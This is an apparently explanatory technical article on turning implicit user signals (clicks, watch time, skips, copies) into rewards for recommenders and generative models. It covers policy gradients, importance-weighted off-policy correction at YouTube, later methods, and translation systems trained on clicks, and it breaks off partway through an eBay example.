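# Clicks, dwell time and skips as reward for generative models, and the risks of optimising engagement

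## What implicit signals are and how they become a reward

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records as a by-product of use, such as which links people click, how long they spend on a page, which sentences they copy and whether they return the next day. Search engines and recommender systems, which rank or suggest existing items, have learned from it for more than two decades. Developers now also use it to train generative models, which produce text, code, images and video. They convert the behaviour into a number, called the reward, and adjust the model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely.

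The established way to train a chatbot on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers or pick the better of two. These people are usually paid annotators working from guidelines, which is expensive, and they are not the ones who asked the question. Users rarely rate anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of them give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas everyone who uses a product produces behavioural data. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small language models that learn from their users, adds that behaviour can reveal a failure that polite words hide. A customer may give up with words that sound like approval, but the shop's records will show no purchase.

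### The main signals

The most familiar signal is the click, which records that a user picked one link, film or headline from those on the screen. People click before they have seen what is behind the link, so a misleading headline can get as many clicks as an honest one. Clicks also depend on what else was on offer, and *Learning through Discernment* notes that researchers who learn from them tend to treat them as relative preferences (this item over that one) rather than absolute judgements. A chat window often has nothing to click.

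Dwell time is how long a user stays with an item or a response; for a video, it is the watch time. A long stay may mean that the user was interested or that something interrupted them. Chang and colleagues paid 59 crowd workers to question language models about topics they partly knew and to rate every answer, while recording mouse position and, through the webcam, gaze about ten times a second. When two answers appeared side by side, workers read the left one faster. They slowed down on long answers, and many paused to fill in the rating or type the next question. These behaviours may have nothing to do with quality, but the recordings still helped predict which answer workers preferred. Models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, close to chance, and adding mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%. The gain is modest, and it comes from paid workers who had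 to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation.

A skip, such as a swipe past a video, can mean something other than rejection. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. It opens with the example of a student who skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping to make her repetitive feed more varied.

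Copying text from an answer suggests that the user found it useful. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy from open-ended conversations, even when satisfied, so a missing copy is as ambiguous as a missing click.

Some implicit signals are specific to generative tools. One is regeneration, when a user asks for another answer to the same prompt. This can look like a complaint even when the user liked the first answer, such as a birthday poem, and wants a second to choose from. Another is acceptance, when a user of a writing or coding tool presses a key to insert the text it suggests. A programmer may accept a suggestion that is half wrong because fixing it is quicker than typing the whole thing.

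A return visit is slower to arrive and harder to interpret. People come back to a tool because their employer pays for it or because yesterday's answer did not work, and someone whose problem has gone away may have no reason to return. It is also hard to tell which of forty replies brought someone back. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes work on Meta's AI assistant, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that very long-term signals such as retention (the share of users still active after a given number of days) can be much harder to model than an immediate reaction.

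### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. It can express dislike as clearly as liking, while implicit feedback mostly yields positive evidence, because users may do nothing for many reasons. Explicit feedback also takes effort, and Li and colleagues report from earlier research that it comes disproportionately from more expressive users.

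The line between implicit and explicit feedback is not sharp. On Meta's assistant, a user can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. This is a deliberate act rather than a by-product of reading, so by the definition above it is explicit feedback. Yet Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal throughout, and Li and colleagues also class "liking" as implicit feedback. Their usage is defensible if explicit feedback means an answer to a direct question about quality, since a user may give a heart to express affection or end a conversation warmly. The label matters less than the kind of error to expect. Hearts come from the minority of users who like to give them, while watch time is recorded for everyone, including people who have fallen asleep.

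Implicit feedback can also be deliberate. Once users believe that skipping trains the feed, some skip in order to train it. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback" and found it especially among people who wanted a more varied or more relevant feed. The log records deliberate and spontaneous skips in the same way, so a developer who treats every skip as spontaneous will misread the users who are steering the feed, who probably have the firmest views about what they want.

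The follow-up message in chat is another doubtful case. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and replies that they wanted only a yes or no, they have criticised the answer without rating it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats such messages as implicit signals of whether the answer was adequate, and builds a training method on them. The evidence on their value is mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted such feedback from two large collections of real conversations and found that using its content improved a model on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a proposal for personalising language models, points out that a follow-up may also have no bearing on the previous answer, as when a user has what they needed and moves on to the next step of the task.

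### Engagement and satisfaction

Engagement is how much people use a system, measured in clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. Satisfaction is how well the output served the user, in the user's own considered judgement. Developers can't observe that judgement directly, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one they want. Engagement is the most readily available proxy because a server can count it.

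*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film information site, with 1,508 users who each took part for at least a month. One of the recommenders was trained to predict the star rating a user would give a film, and another to predict whether the user would act on the recommendation at all. The action-based recommender drew more page views and more interaction, but also more low ratings, more clicks on "not interested" and more effort spent browsing. This negative engagement went with lower satisfaction. Total activity rose partly because people were working harder to find something. MovieLens users are unusual in that most of what they do on the site is rate films, but that habit let the researchers see the low ratings alongside the extra activity. On most platforms the low ratings would not exist, and the extra page views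 would look like success.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a platform that aims only to make users happy can still make them worse off, because it treats all behaviour as evidence of preference when some of it is impulsive. Similarly, a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the model, longer sessions do mean happier users if impulse plays no role.

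In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds around their stated values. Their reflections suggested that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms' incentives. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Changing a platform's incentives would not help if it still could not distinguish what users value from what they consume on impulse.

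### From a click to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning has its own names for the pieces. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given a context: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ in context $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for that output, for instance 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. For a given context, training tries to raise the average reward,

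$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

A policy gradient method moves $\theta$ in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. The rewards do not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating, and by the chain rule the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

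Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the same derivation to whole sequences of words. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. Because the right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, a developer can estimate it by letting the model answer people and recording what they do, without a theory of why they click.

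Suppose an assistant answers a request for a dinner idea with one of two replies, each containing a link to a recipe. Users click the link in reply A 30% of the time and the link in reply B 10% of the time, but the developer does not know this. The assistant chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter. At the start $\theta = 0, so each reply has probability one half. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B, which are initially $+0.5$ and $-0.5$.

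The assistant now answers 100 requests. Suppose that it gives each reply 50 times and that the clicks fall exactly at their average rates, 15 for A and 5 for B. The 80 answers without a click have reward 0 and contribute nothing, so the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{15 \times 0.5 + 5 \times (-0.5)}{100} = 0.05.$$

The update multiplies this by the learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$. With a learning rate of 10, which is far too large for real use but makes the change easy to see, $\theta$ becomes 0.5. The probability of A rises from 50% to 62% and the expected click rate from 20% to 22.4%. The five clicks on B pushed $\theta$ the other way, but the clicks on A outweighed them. If the developer repeats the procedure, A's share keeps climbing towards 100%, even though one user in ten clicks on B and some of those users may have no use for A.

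Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before they multiply. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen output does not change the expected gradient and can reduce the noise in the estimate. In the dinner example the average reward is 0.2, so a click now counts as 0.8 and an ignored link as −0.2, and the total is still 0.05. A reply whose link is ignored now receives a small penalty, whatever the user's reason for not clicking.

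### Why the data must come from the current model

The formula averages over outputs of the current policy, and learning from such outputs is called on-policy. Learning from outputs that another model produced, including last week's version of the same model, is off-policy, and the formula does not hold for it without changes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the makers of the Cursor code editor train its suggestions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, and write that the method "only works if the actions are sampled from the policy being optimized".

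The dinner example makes the damage easy to see. Suppose the 100 answers come from an older model that gave reply B nine times out of ten. The log then holds 10 showings of A with 3 clicks and 90 showings of B with 9 clicks. The current model still sits at one half each. Put these counts into the formula and the result is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 9 \times (-0.5)}{100} = -0.03.$$

The update now moves towards B only because the old model showed it more, even though users click B a third as often as the other reply. Subtracting the average reward corrects the sign in this two-reply case, but the step is then only 0.018, about a third of the correct size.

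Companies hold enormous logs of this kind, but the feedback in them depends on the logging policy, which is the model that was running when users left it. A developer can deploy each new version quickly and collect new feedback, or keep the old records and correct them with importance weights. These weights scale each logged reward by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce that output than the logging policy was.

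### Using the signal directly, or a prediction of it

The dinner assistant used the click itself as its reward, which is the more direct of two common ways to turn implicit signals into a reward. This method needs real users at every step, because an output can receive a reward only after somebody has seen it, so all trial and error happens on the public.

On the other route, the developer first trains a reward model to predict the feedback an output would get. It learns from past outputs, labelled 1 for a click and 0 for none, to give each output a probability of being clicked. For reply A, with 15 clicks in 50 showings, the best-fitting prediction is 0.3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as replacing the environment, which supplies the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, as a game supplies its score. The reward model can score thousands of replies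 an hour that no user has ever read, and since the current policy writes those replies, the training is on-policy again. Old data is still a problem, though, because the reward model learned from what an earlier policy showed users and may be badly wrong about anything else. Han and colleagues take this route with a model that predicts hearts, and Wang and colleagues with one that predicts copies.

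The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If four candidate answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Best-of-N can change behaviour considerably without changing the model's parameters. If a dinner assistant still picks A and B with equal probability, but draws four replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, and A scores higher than B, it will show A unless all four draws are B. The user therefore sees A about 94% of the time. Lambert uses the term "best-of-N" only for selection at the moment of answering, and calls the method rejection sampling when the developer then trains the model on the winners. Han and colleagues train on the winners, with N = 4, but still call their procedure best-of-N.

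However the reward is used, training optimises only the measured quantity. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies this to the training of language models.

The standard precaution is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training began. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

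$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, so a larger $\beta$ penalises drift more heavily. The penalty is especially large when the new model gives high probability to outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce, such as the repetitive or garbled text that over-optimised models tend to generate. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, present in most RLHF systems as of 2026, and shows that the policy maximising this objective multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one.

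The dinner assistant's reference model gives each reply half the time. A weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ lets A's share rise to 88%, while $\beta = 1$ limits it to 55%. The developer has to choose $\beta$, and the penalty applies equally whether a reply gets its clicks because the recipe is better or because the title is more tempting.

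## YouTube's recommender and the correction for old logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube dealt with the problem of old logs, which it faced at an unusual scale. The system selects existing videos rather than generating new ones, but its policy is the same kind of object as a language model's, with several million videos as the possible outputs.

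The network processes a user's viewing history item by item, condenses it into a list of numbers called the user state, and uses that to nominate videos. It is one of many models that nominate videos, and a separate ranking model selects which nominations the user sees. The reward is zero for a video the user ignores. Otherwise it reflects activity such as clicks and watch time, added up over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it also includes what the user watches after that video.

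YouTube could not train its recommender on-policy, because it collected feedback for several hours at a time and the model went through many updates before the next version went live. The logs also came from other recommenders, some of them very different and outside the team's control. The team could not train the model in a simulator either, because they knew of none that simulated viewers realistically.

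### What an uncorrected learner learns

Chen and colleagues show the damage in a simulation with ten items. Item $i$ always earns reward $i$, so the best policy shows item 10 every time. The logging policy shows worse items more often, with probability $\pi_0(i) = (11-i)/55$ for item $i$. Item 1 therefore appears in 18% of the records and item 10 in fewer than 2%.

Suppose the learner applies the ordinary policy gradient to these records. Its average update is

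$$\sum_i \pi_0(i)\, r(i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i).$$

This is also the gradient of $\sum_i \pi_0(i)\, r(i) \log \pi_\theta(i)$, the quantity a statistician would maximise to fit $\pi_\theta$ to a set of examples in which item $i$ counts $\pi_0(i)\,r(i)$ times. The best fit copies those proportions:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{\pi_0(i)\, r(i)}{\sum_j \pi_0(j)\, r(j)} = \frac{i\,(11-i)}{220}.$$

The learner ends up picking each item in proportion to its reward times its exposure in the log. It picks items 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6% each, and item 10 only 4.5% of the time, the same as item 1. Its average reward is 5.5, which is better than the logging policy's 4 but no better than ignoring the rewards and picking items uniformly at random. More data does not help, because the learner has fitted the log correctly and the log is skewed towards the items the old policy showed most. In the worst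 case, where the old policy always showed item 1, the new one would do the same.

### Weighting each record

The remedy is to multiply and divide by the logging policy's probability. For a context $x$ and output $y$,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

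The left side is the gradient the developer wants. The right side is an average over the old policy's outputs, which the developer can estimate from the log by multiplying each record's contribution by its importance weight $w = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$.

The dinner assistant shows that this works. The old model had shown reply A 10 times for 3 clicks and reply B 90 times for 9 clicks, and the current model gives each reply half the time. A's weight is $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and B's is $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. The estimate becomes

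$$\frac{3 \times 5 \times 0.5 + 9 \times 0.56 \times (-0.5)}{100} = 0.05,$$

exactly what the assistant got from its own answers. In the ten-item simulation the corrected update changes item $i$'s score in proportion to $\pi_\theta(i)\,(i - J)$, where $J$ is the current average reward. Items that earn more than the average gain probability, which raises the average, and the process stops only when item 10 has everything.

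The correction works only if the old policy gave some probability to every output that the new policy might choose. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) call this requirement common support in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*. If the log had contained no showings of item 10, the corrected learner would have settled on item 9. YouTube therefore made its recommendations partly random. It filled some places with the most probable videos and drew the rest from a longer shortlist, because fully random choices could have shown people inappropriate videos.

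### Long sessions and unknown logging policies

The single ratio is exact when one choice leads to one reward. A YouTube session is a chain of choices, and each recommendation affects what the user does next. The exact weight therefore multiplies the ratio for the current choice by the ratios for all the later choices that contributed to the reward, and by another ratio for how often each policy brings users to this state. This product can quickly become very large. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, their ratios multiply to 1,024.

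Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice. They cite a proof that bounds the resulting error, but the bound grows with the distance between the two policies. They also reject methods that keep each new policy close to the last one, arguing that YouTube's catalogue and audience change too fast. The approximation therefore had to work when the policies were far apart, where the bound is weakest.

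The team also did not know $\pi_0$. Several systems had produced the log, and some of them always chose the same video in a given situation, so their recorded probability would have been 0 or 1. The team therefore trained a second output layer on the same network to predict which video the mixture of old systems would show. They trained it on every logged video, including those with zero reward, because leaving those out would have distorted the estimate. Training this layer did not alter the user state that it shared with the main policy.

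Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that weights based on estimated probabilities often give a smaller error than weights based on the true ones, if the estimates come from the same data that the weights will correct. Suppose a policy shows reply A with probability 10% but by chance shows it 14 times in 100. The estimate of 14% describes this log better than the true figure does. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, found that an estimate that takes more of the history into account lowers the variance in large samples but adds bias in small ones. Both papers are about evaluating a policy from a log rather than training one, so they support YouTube's choice only indirectly.

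### Bias and variance

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average, but a developer has only one log, and the estimate from it can be far off. For example, a developer might use 100 records from the ten-item simulation to estimate the value of always showing item 10, which is 10. Item 10 has weight 55 and every other item has weight 0, so each appearance of item 10 adds 5.5 to the estimate. The estimate is 0 if item 10 is missing from the log, which happens 16% of the time, 11 if it appears twice and 16.5 if it appears three times. The average over many logs is exactly 10, so the estimator has no bias, but its variance, the scatter around that average, is large.

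Real logs can be much worse. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) uses 12.4 million recommendations from the Open Bandit Dataset, a public log with 80 items, to train a model that predicts clicks under a policy that picks items at random. The largest weight is 12,500 and the effective-sample fraction is 0.16%, so the weighted log carries roughly as much information as 20,000 unweighted records.

The crudest remedy is to cap the weight at some number $c$ and use $\min(w, c)$. YouTube's production cap was $e^3$, or about 20. A cap keeps any single record from dominating an update, but it introduces some bias towards whatever the old policy showed often. In the ten-item simulation, item 10's weight would reach the cap once its probability passed 37%. Its weight would then stop growing while item 9's continued to grow, and the learner would end up showing item 9 about 59% of the time and item 10 the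 other 41%, however much data it had. The average reward would be 9.4 instead of 10, still well above the uncorrected learner's 5.5. Developers usually choose the cap by trial and error. For a related scheme, *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

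Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records $n$:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, this gives exactly 10 once item 10 has appeared, because a large weight now increases both the numerator and the denominator. The estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears in large ones.

A baseline $b$ can do similar work. As in on-policy learning, the developer subtracts it from every reward, and to estimate a value rather than a gradient adds it back at the end:

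$$\hat V = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i (r_i - b).$$

With $b = 8$, the estimate from 100 records is 8 if item 10 never appears, 9.1 if it appears once and 10.2 if it appears twice. The average is still 10, but each appearance adds only a fifth as much to the estimate as before.

Doubly robust estimation replaces the constant with the output of a reward model, $\hat r(x,y)$, which can differ between outputs:

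$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\, \hat r(x_i,y) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the reward model's forecast for the new policy, and the second uses the log to correct the forecast's errors. The estimate is unbiased if either the logging probabilities or the reward model is right, hence the name. In practice, both tend to fail on the same outputs. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) points out that reward models extrapolate badly to outputs that are rare in the log, and that these outputs also have the most volatile weights.

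Gupta and colleagues prove that self-normalisation, a baseline and a doubly robust estimator with a constant reward model all produce the same training gradient when their constants match. They also derive the constant that minimises the gradient's variance. It is an average of the logged rewards in which each record counts in proportion to the squared length of its weighted gradient. In their simulations, this constant led to better policies than a hand-tuned one. Its advantage was slight when they estimated the value of a policy on real logs from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. The average error was 12.8% for plain weighting, 11.1% for self-normalisation, 11.4% for a doubly robust estimator and 10.8% for their own baseline, and the last three are well within one standard deviation of each other.

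Chen and colleagues found that capping the importance weights helped most at YouTube. They also tried self-normalised weights and a KL penalty for moving away from the logging policy, but saw no further improvement from either.

### A page of several videos

A learner that has found the single best item puts all its probability there, which is a poor way to fill a page. Chen and colleagues treat the page as $K$ independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. One draw misses video $y$ with probability $1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the video makes it onto the page with probability

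$$\alpha_\theta(y \mid x) = 1 - \big(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^K.$$

They then train the policy to raise $\alpha_\theta$ for rewarding videos instead of $\pi_\theta$. By the chain rule, this multiplies each record's weight by

$$\lambda_K = \frac{\partial \alpha_\theta}{\partial \pi_\theta} = K\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, a video whose probability is close to zero gets an update 16 times as strong as before. The multiplier falls to 3.3 at a probability of 10%, and to below 0.1 at 30%, when the video is almost certain to appear on the page. Training therefore almost stops raising the probability of such a video, which leaves more probability for others.

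A second simulation fills two places from ten items, of which one is worth 10, one is worth 9 and eight are worth 1. All ten appear equally often in the log. The ordinary correction puts nearly all the probability on the first item, so both draws usually return the same item. With the top-K multiplier, the second item keeps a substantial share, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) estimates at about 40% from the published plot.

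The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's expected reward does not depend on the other videos shown with it. The second assumption fails when, for example, the page shows two clips of the same goal.

### The live experiments

Chen and colleagues evaluated each component with an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system. Their main metric was the total time users spent watching videos.

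| Change | Compared with | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | The same amount of data without them | +0.07% | not reported |
| One-step importance weights | Records weighted by reward alone | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier, $K=16$ | One-step importance weights alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| $K=1$ | $K=16$ | −0.66% | not reported |
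| $K=2$ | $K=16$ | −0.35% | not reported |
| $K=32$ | $K=16$ | about the same | not reported |
| $K=8$ | $K=16$ | +0.15% | not reported |
| Weight cap of about 148 | Weight cap of about 20 | −0.52% | not reported |

The gains cannot be added up because once YouTube adopted a change, the improved system produced the logs for the next test and served as its control. The first row comes from an experiment in which only 5% of users received randomised recommendations. Serving such recommendations without training on them had not significantly changed watch time.

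The plain off-policy correction had the effect predicted in simulation. The share of nominations from outside the set of videos the old model favoured nearly tripled, but people watched for no longer than before. They did open more videos, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater enjoyment, though the MovieLens experiment showed that extra activity is weak evidence of enjoyment. When the top-K multiplier later produced more watch time from slightly fewer videos, the paper interpreted that as a better experience too. Both interpretations may be right, but the study included no survey to test either one. Rawat notes that the paper reports no explicit measures of quality or diversity, and that no experiment isolates the benefit of counting rewards several hours ahead.

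The evidence for the cap is firmer. Loosening it reduced watch time by 0.52%, more than half the gain from the top-K multiplier. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learner began to favour a few rare videos that had done well by chance.

### What later work changes

In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2025) question whether importance weighting is worthwhile. They argue that research has focused on better estimators when the main bottleneck is optimisation. The corrected update for an item contains the factor $\pi_\theta(i)$. With a million items and a policy that initially gives every item equal probability, this factor is one in a million, so the update barely changes the probability of even an excellent item. They prove that such objectives can leave a learner stuck for a number of steps that grows with the number of items, and can contain exponentially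 many poor local maxima.

Their alternative is to maximise a weighted log-likelihood, in which each record contributes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ times a fixed weight, such as its reward divided by the larger of $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. The factor $\pi_\theta$ disappears from the update, and for simple models the objective has only one peak. On benchmarks built from film, streaming and book data, with 60,000 to one million items, this family of methods beat every importance-weighted objective they tried and was much less sensitive to batch size and learning rate. Capping still introduces bias. In YouTube's ten-item simulation, the top choice would still be item 10 with a threshold of 0.02, but would become item 6 with a threshold of 0.1. The value of the weighted log-likelihood is also useless for estimating how well a policy will do.

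The simplest method in the family weights each record by its reward and ignores $\pi_0$. This is the uncorrected learner that did so badly in the simulation, but Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, recommend it because the previous policy in a working recommender is usually decent and companies update often. The ten-item example gives this some support. If the learner deploys its policy, collects a fresh log and trains again, each round multiplies the proportions by the reward once more, and after seven rounds item 10 is the most probable choice, even from that poor starting policy. The method may therefore suit a company that retrains daily, but not one that trains once on an archive.

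Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) restore part of the correction that YouTube left out. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, they train a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, and treat an unbroken run of recommended tracks as one session. A like earns 1, and listening earns up to 0.1 more, depending on how much of the track the user heard. A transformer processes the whole history in one pass, so calculating the ratios for later choices takes little compute. The weight is the product of these ratios, up to a set number.

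By a doubly robust estimate, the session reward is 0.613 without any correction, 0.625 with YouTube's single ratio, 0.631 with ten ratios and 0.630 with fifteen. Most of the improvement comes from the single ratio, and the next nine add about 1%. The best cap on the weights was 0.5, which is surprisingly low. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated old one, so every weight starts at 1 and the cap cuts it to 0.5. Equal weights have no effect because the update also divides by their sum. The correction begins to matter only when the new policy becomes less than half as likely as the old one to make a run of choices, and it then gives those records less weight. It hardly ever gives a rare success more weight, which was the original reason for using the weights.

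These are all offline estimates, and they vary with the estimator used. The doubly robust estimate is the same for caps of 10 and 0.5, while the purely importance-weighted estimate is much higher for 0.5. The importance-weighted estimate for the trained policy is 1.47, but sessions in the test data averaged 0.59. Matveev and colleagues attribute this gap to clipped weights and an imperfect estimate of the old policy. They have not yet tried the method on live users.

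## Translations, advertisements and film descriptions trained on clicks

A recommender picks an item from a catalogue. A language model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each choice depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its importance weight is a product too:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

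Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the text.

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of a text. If the new model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the old one did, the text's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it makes each of them 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. The first text therefore counts about 500 million times as much as the second.

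Most texts fall between these extremes, but even small differences per token compound over a long text. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances and independently of the others. The average weight is still 1. But at 100 tokens, the log carries only about as much information as an unweighted log 37% of its size. At 1,000 tokens the figure is about 0.005%, so a million logged answers carry roughly as much information as 48 unweighted ones. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with older data, also notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length.

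YouTube had a milder version of this problem with long viewing sessions, and kept only the ratio for the current choice. The equivalent for text is to weight each token by its own ratio. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that these weights correct the choice of each token but not the mix of sentence openings before it, which still comes from the old model. Training therefore improves an approximation of the real objective, and the approximation is reliable only while the two models stay close. Another method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the ratios, so a text with a ratio of 1.1 at every token gets a weight of 1.1 whatever its length. Such shortcuts are reasonable when the data is a few updates old, but harder to justify for an archive of last year's clicks.

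### Texts that the old model never showed

Common support, the other condition for importance weighting, is also harder to meet with text. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a length of 100 allow $30{,}000^{100}$ different outputs, a number with 448 digits. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the entries in any log. If the new model prefers a phrasing that the old one never used, the log contains no reward for that phrasing, so importance weighting has nothing to rescale.

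Commercial translation systems make this worse by always showing their most probable translation, because they do not want to show customers an inferior one. This is called deterministic logging. The old policy's probability is then 1 for the translation it showed and 0 for every other, and the weight shrinks to the new model's own probability. The estimated value of the new model becomes

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

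Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, show how learning from this formula goes wrong. Suppose the log holds one translation with reward 0.9 and another, of a different sentence, with reward 0.2. The formula reaches its highest value, 0.55, when the model gives both translations a probability of 1. Reducing the bad translation's probability to 0 lowers the value to 0.45, so the model learns to copy the old system's bad translations as well as its good ones.

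Self-normalisation helps by dividing by the sum of the new model's probabilities instead of by $n$. Copying both translations still scores 0.55, but copying only the good one now scores 0.9. Subtracting the average reward also works, because the bad translation then counts against the model. Neither remedy determines what the model should write instead. Lawrence and colleagues rely on varied inputs for that, because the same words appear in many sentences and receive higher rewards in some than in others. They gained up to 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. However, they had no users and computed the feedback from the human translations.

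### Product titles on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used feedback from real shoppers to try to improve a model that translated eBay's English product titles into Spanish. The model had not been trained on product titles, but the researchers had logs from an earlier system that had translated many of them.

Shoppers rated 69,412 translated titles from one to five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of these translations, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), and the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the annotators rated at 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that shoppers were rating the picture, the product or the whole transaction. Training on the stars, with a self-normalised version of the formula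 above, lowered the model's BLEU score from 28.38 to 28.19, and training on randomly shuffled stars gave the same result.

The behavioural signal came from clicks on search results. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, and eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. When the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored the query with it. After filtering out likely search and translation errors, the team had 164,065 such records.

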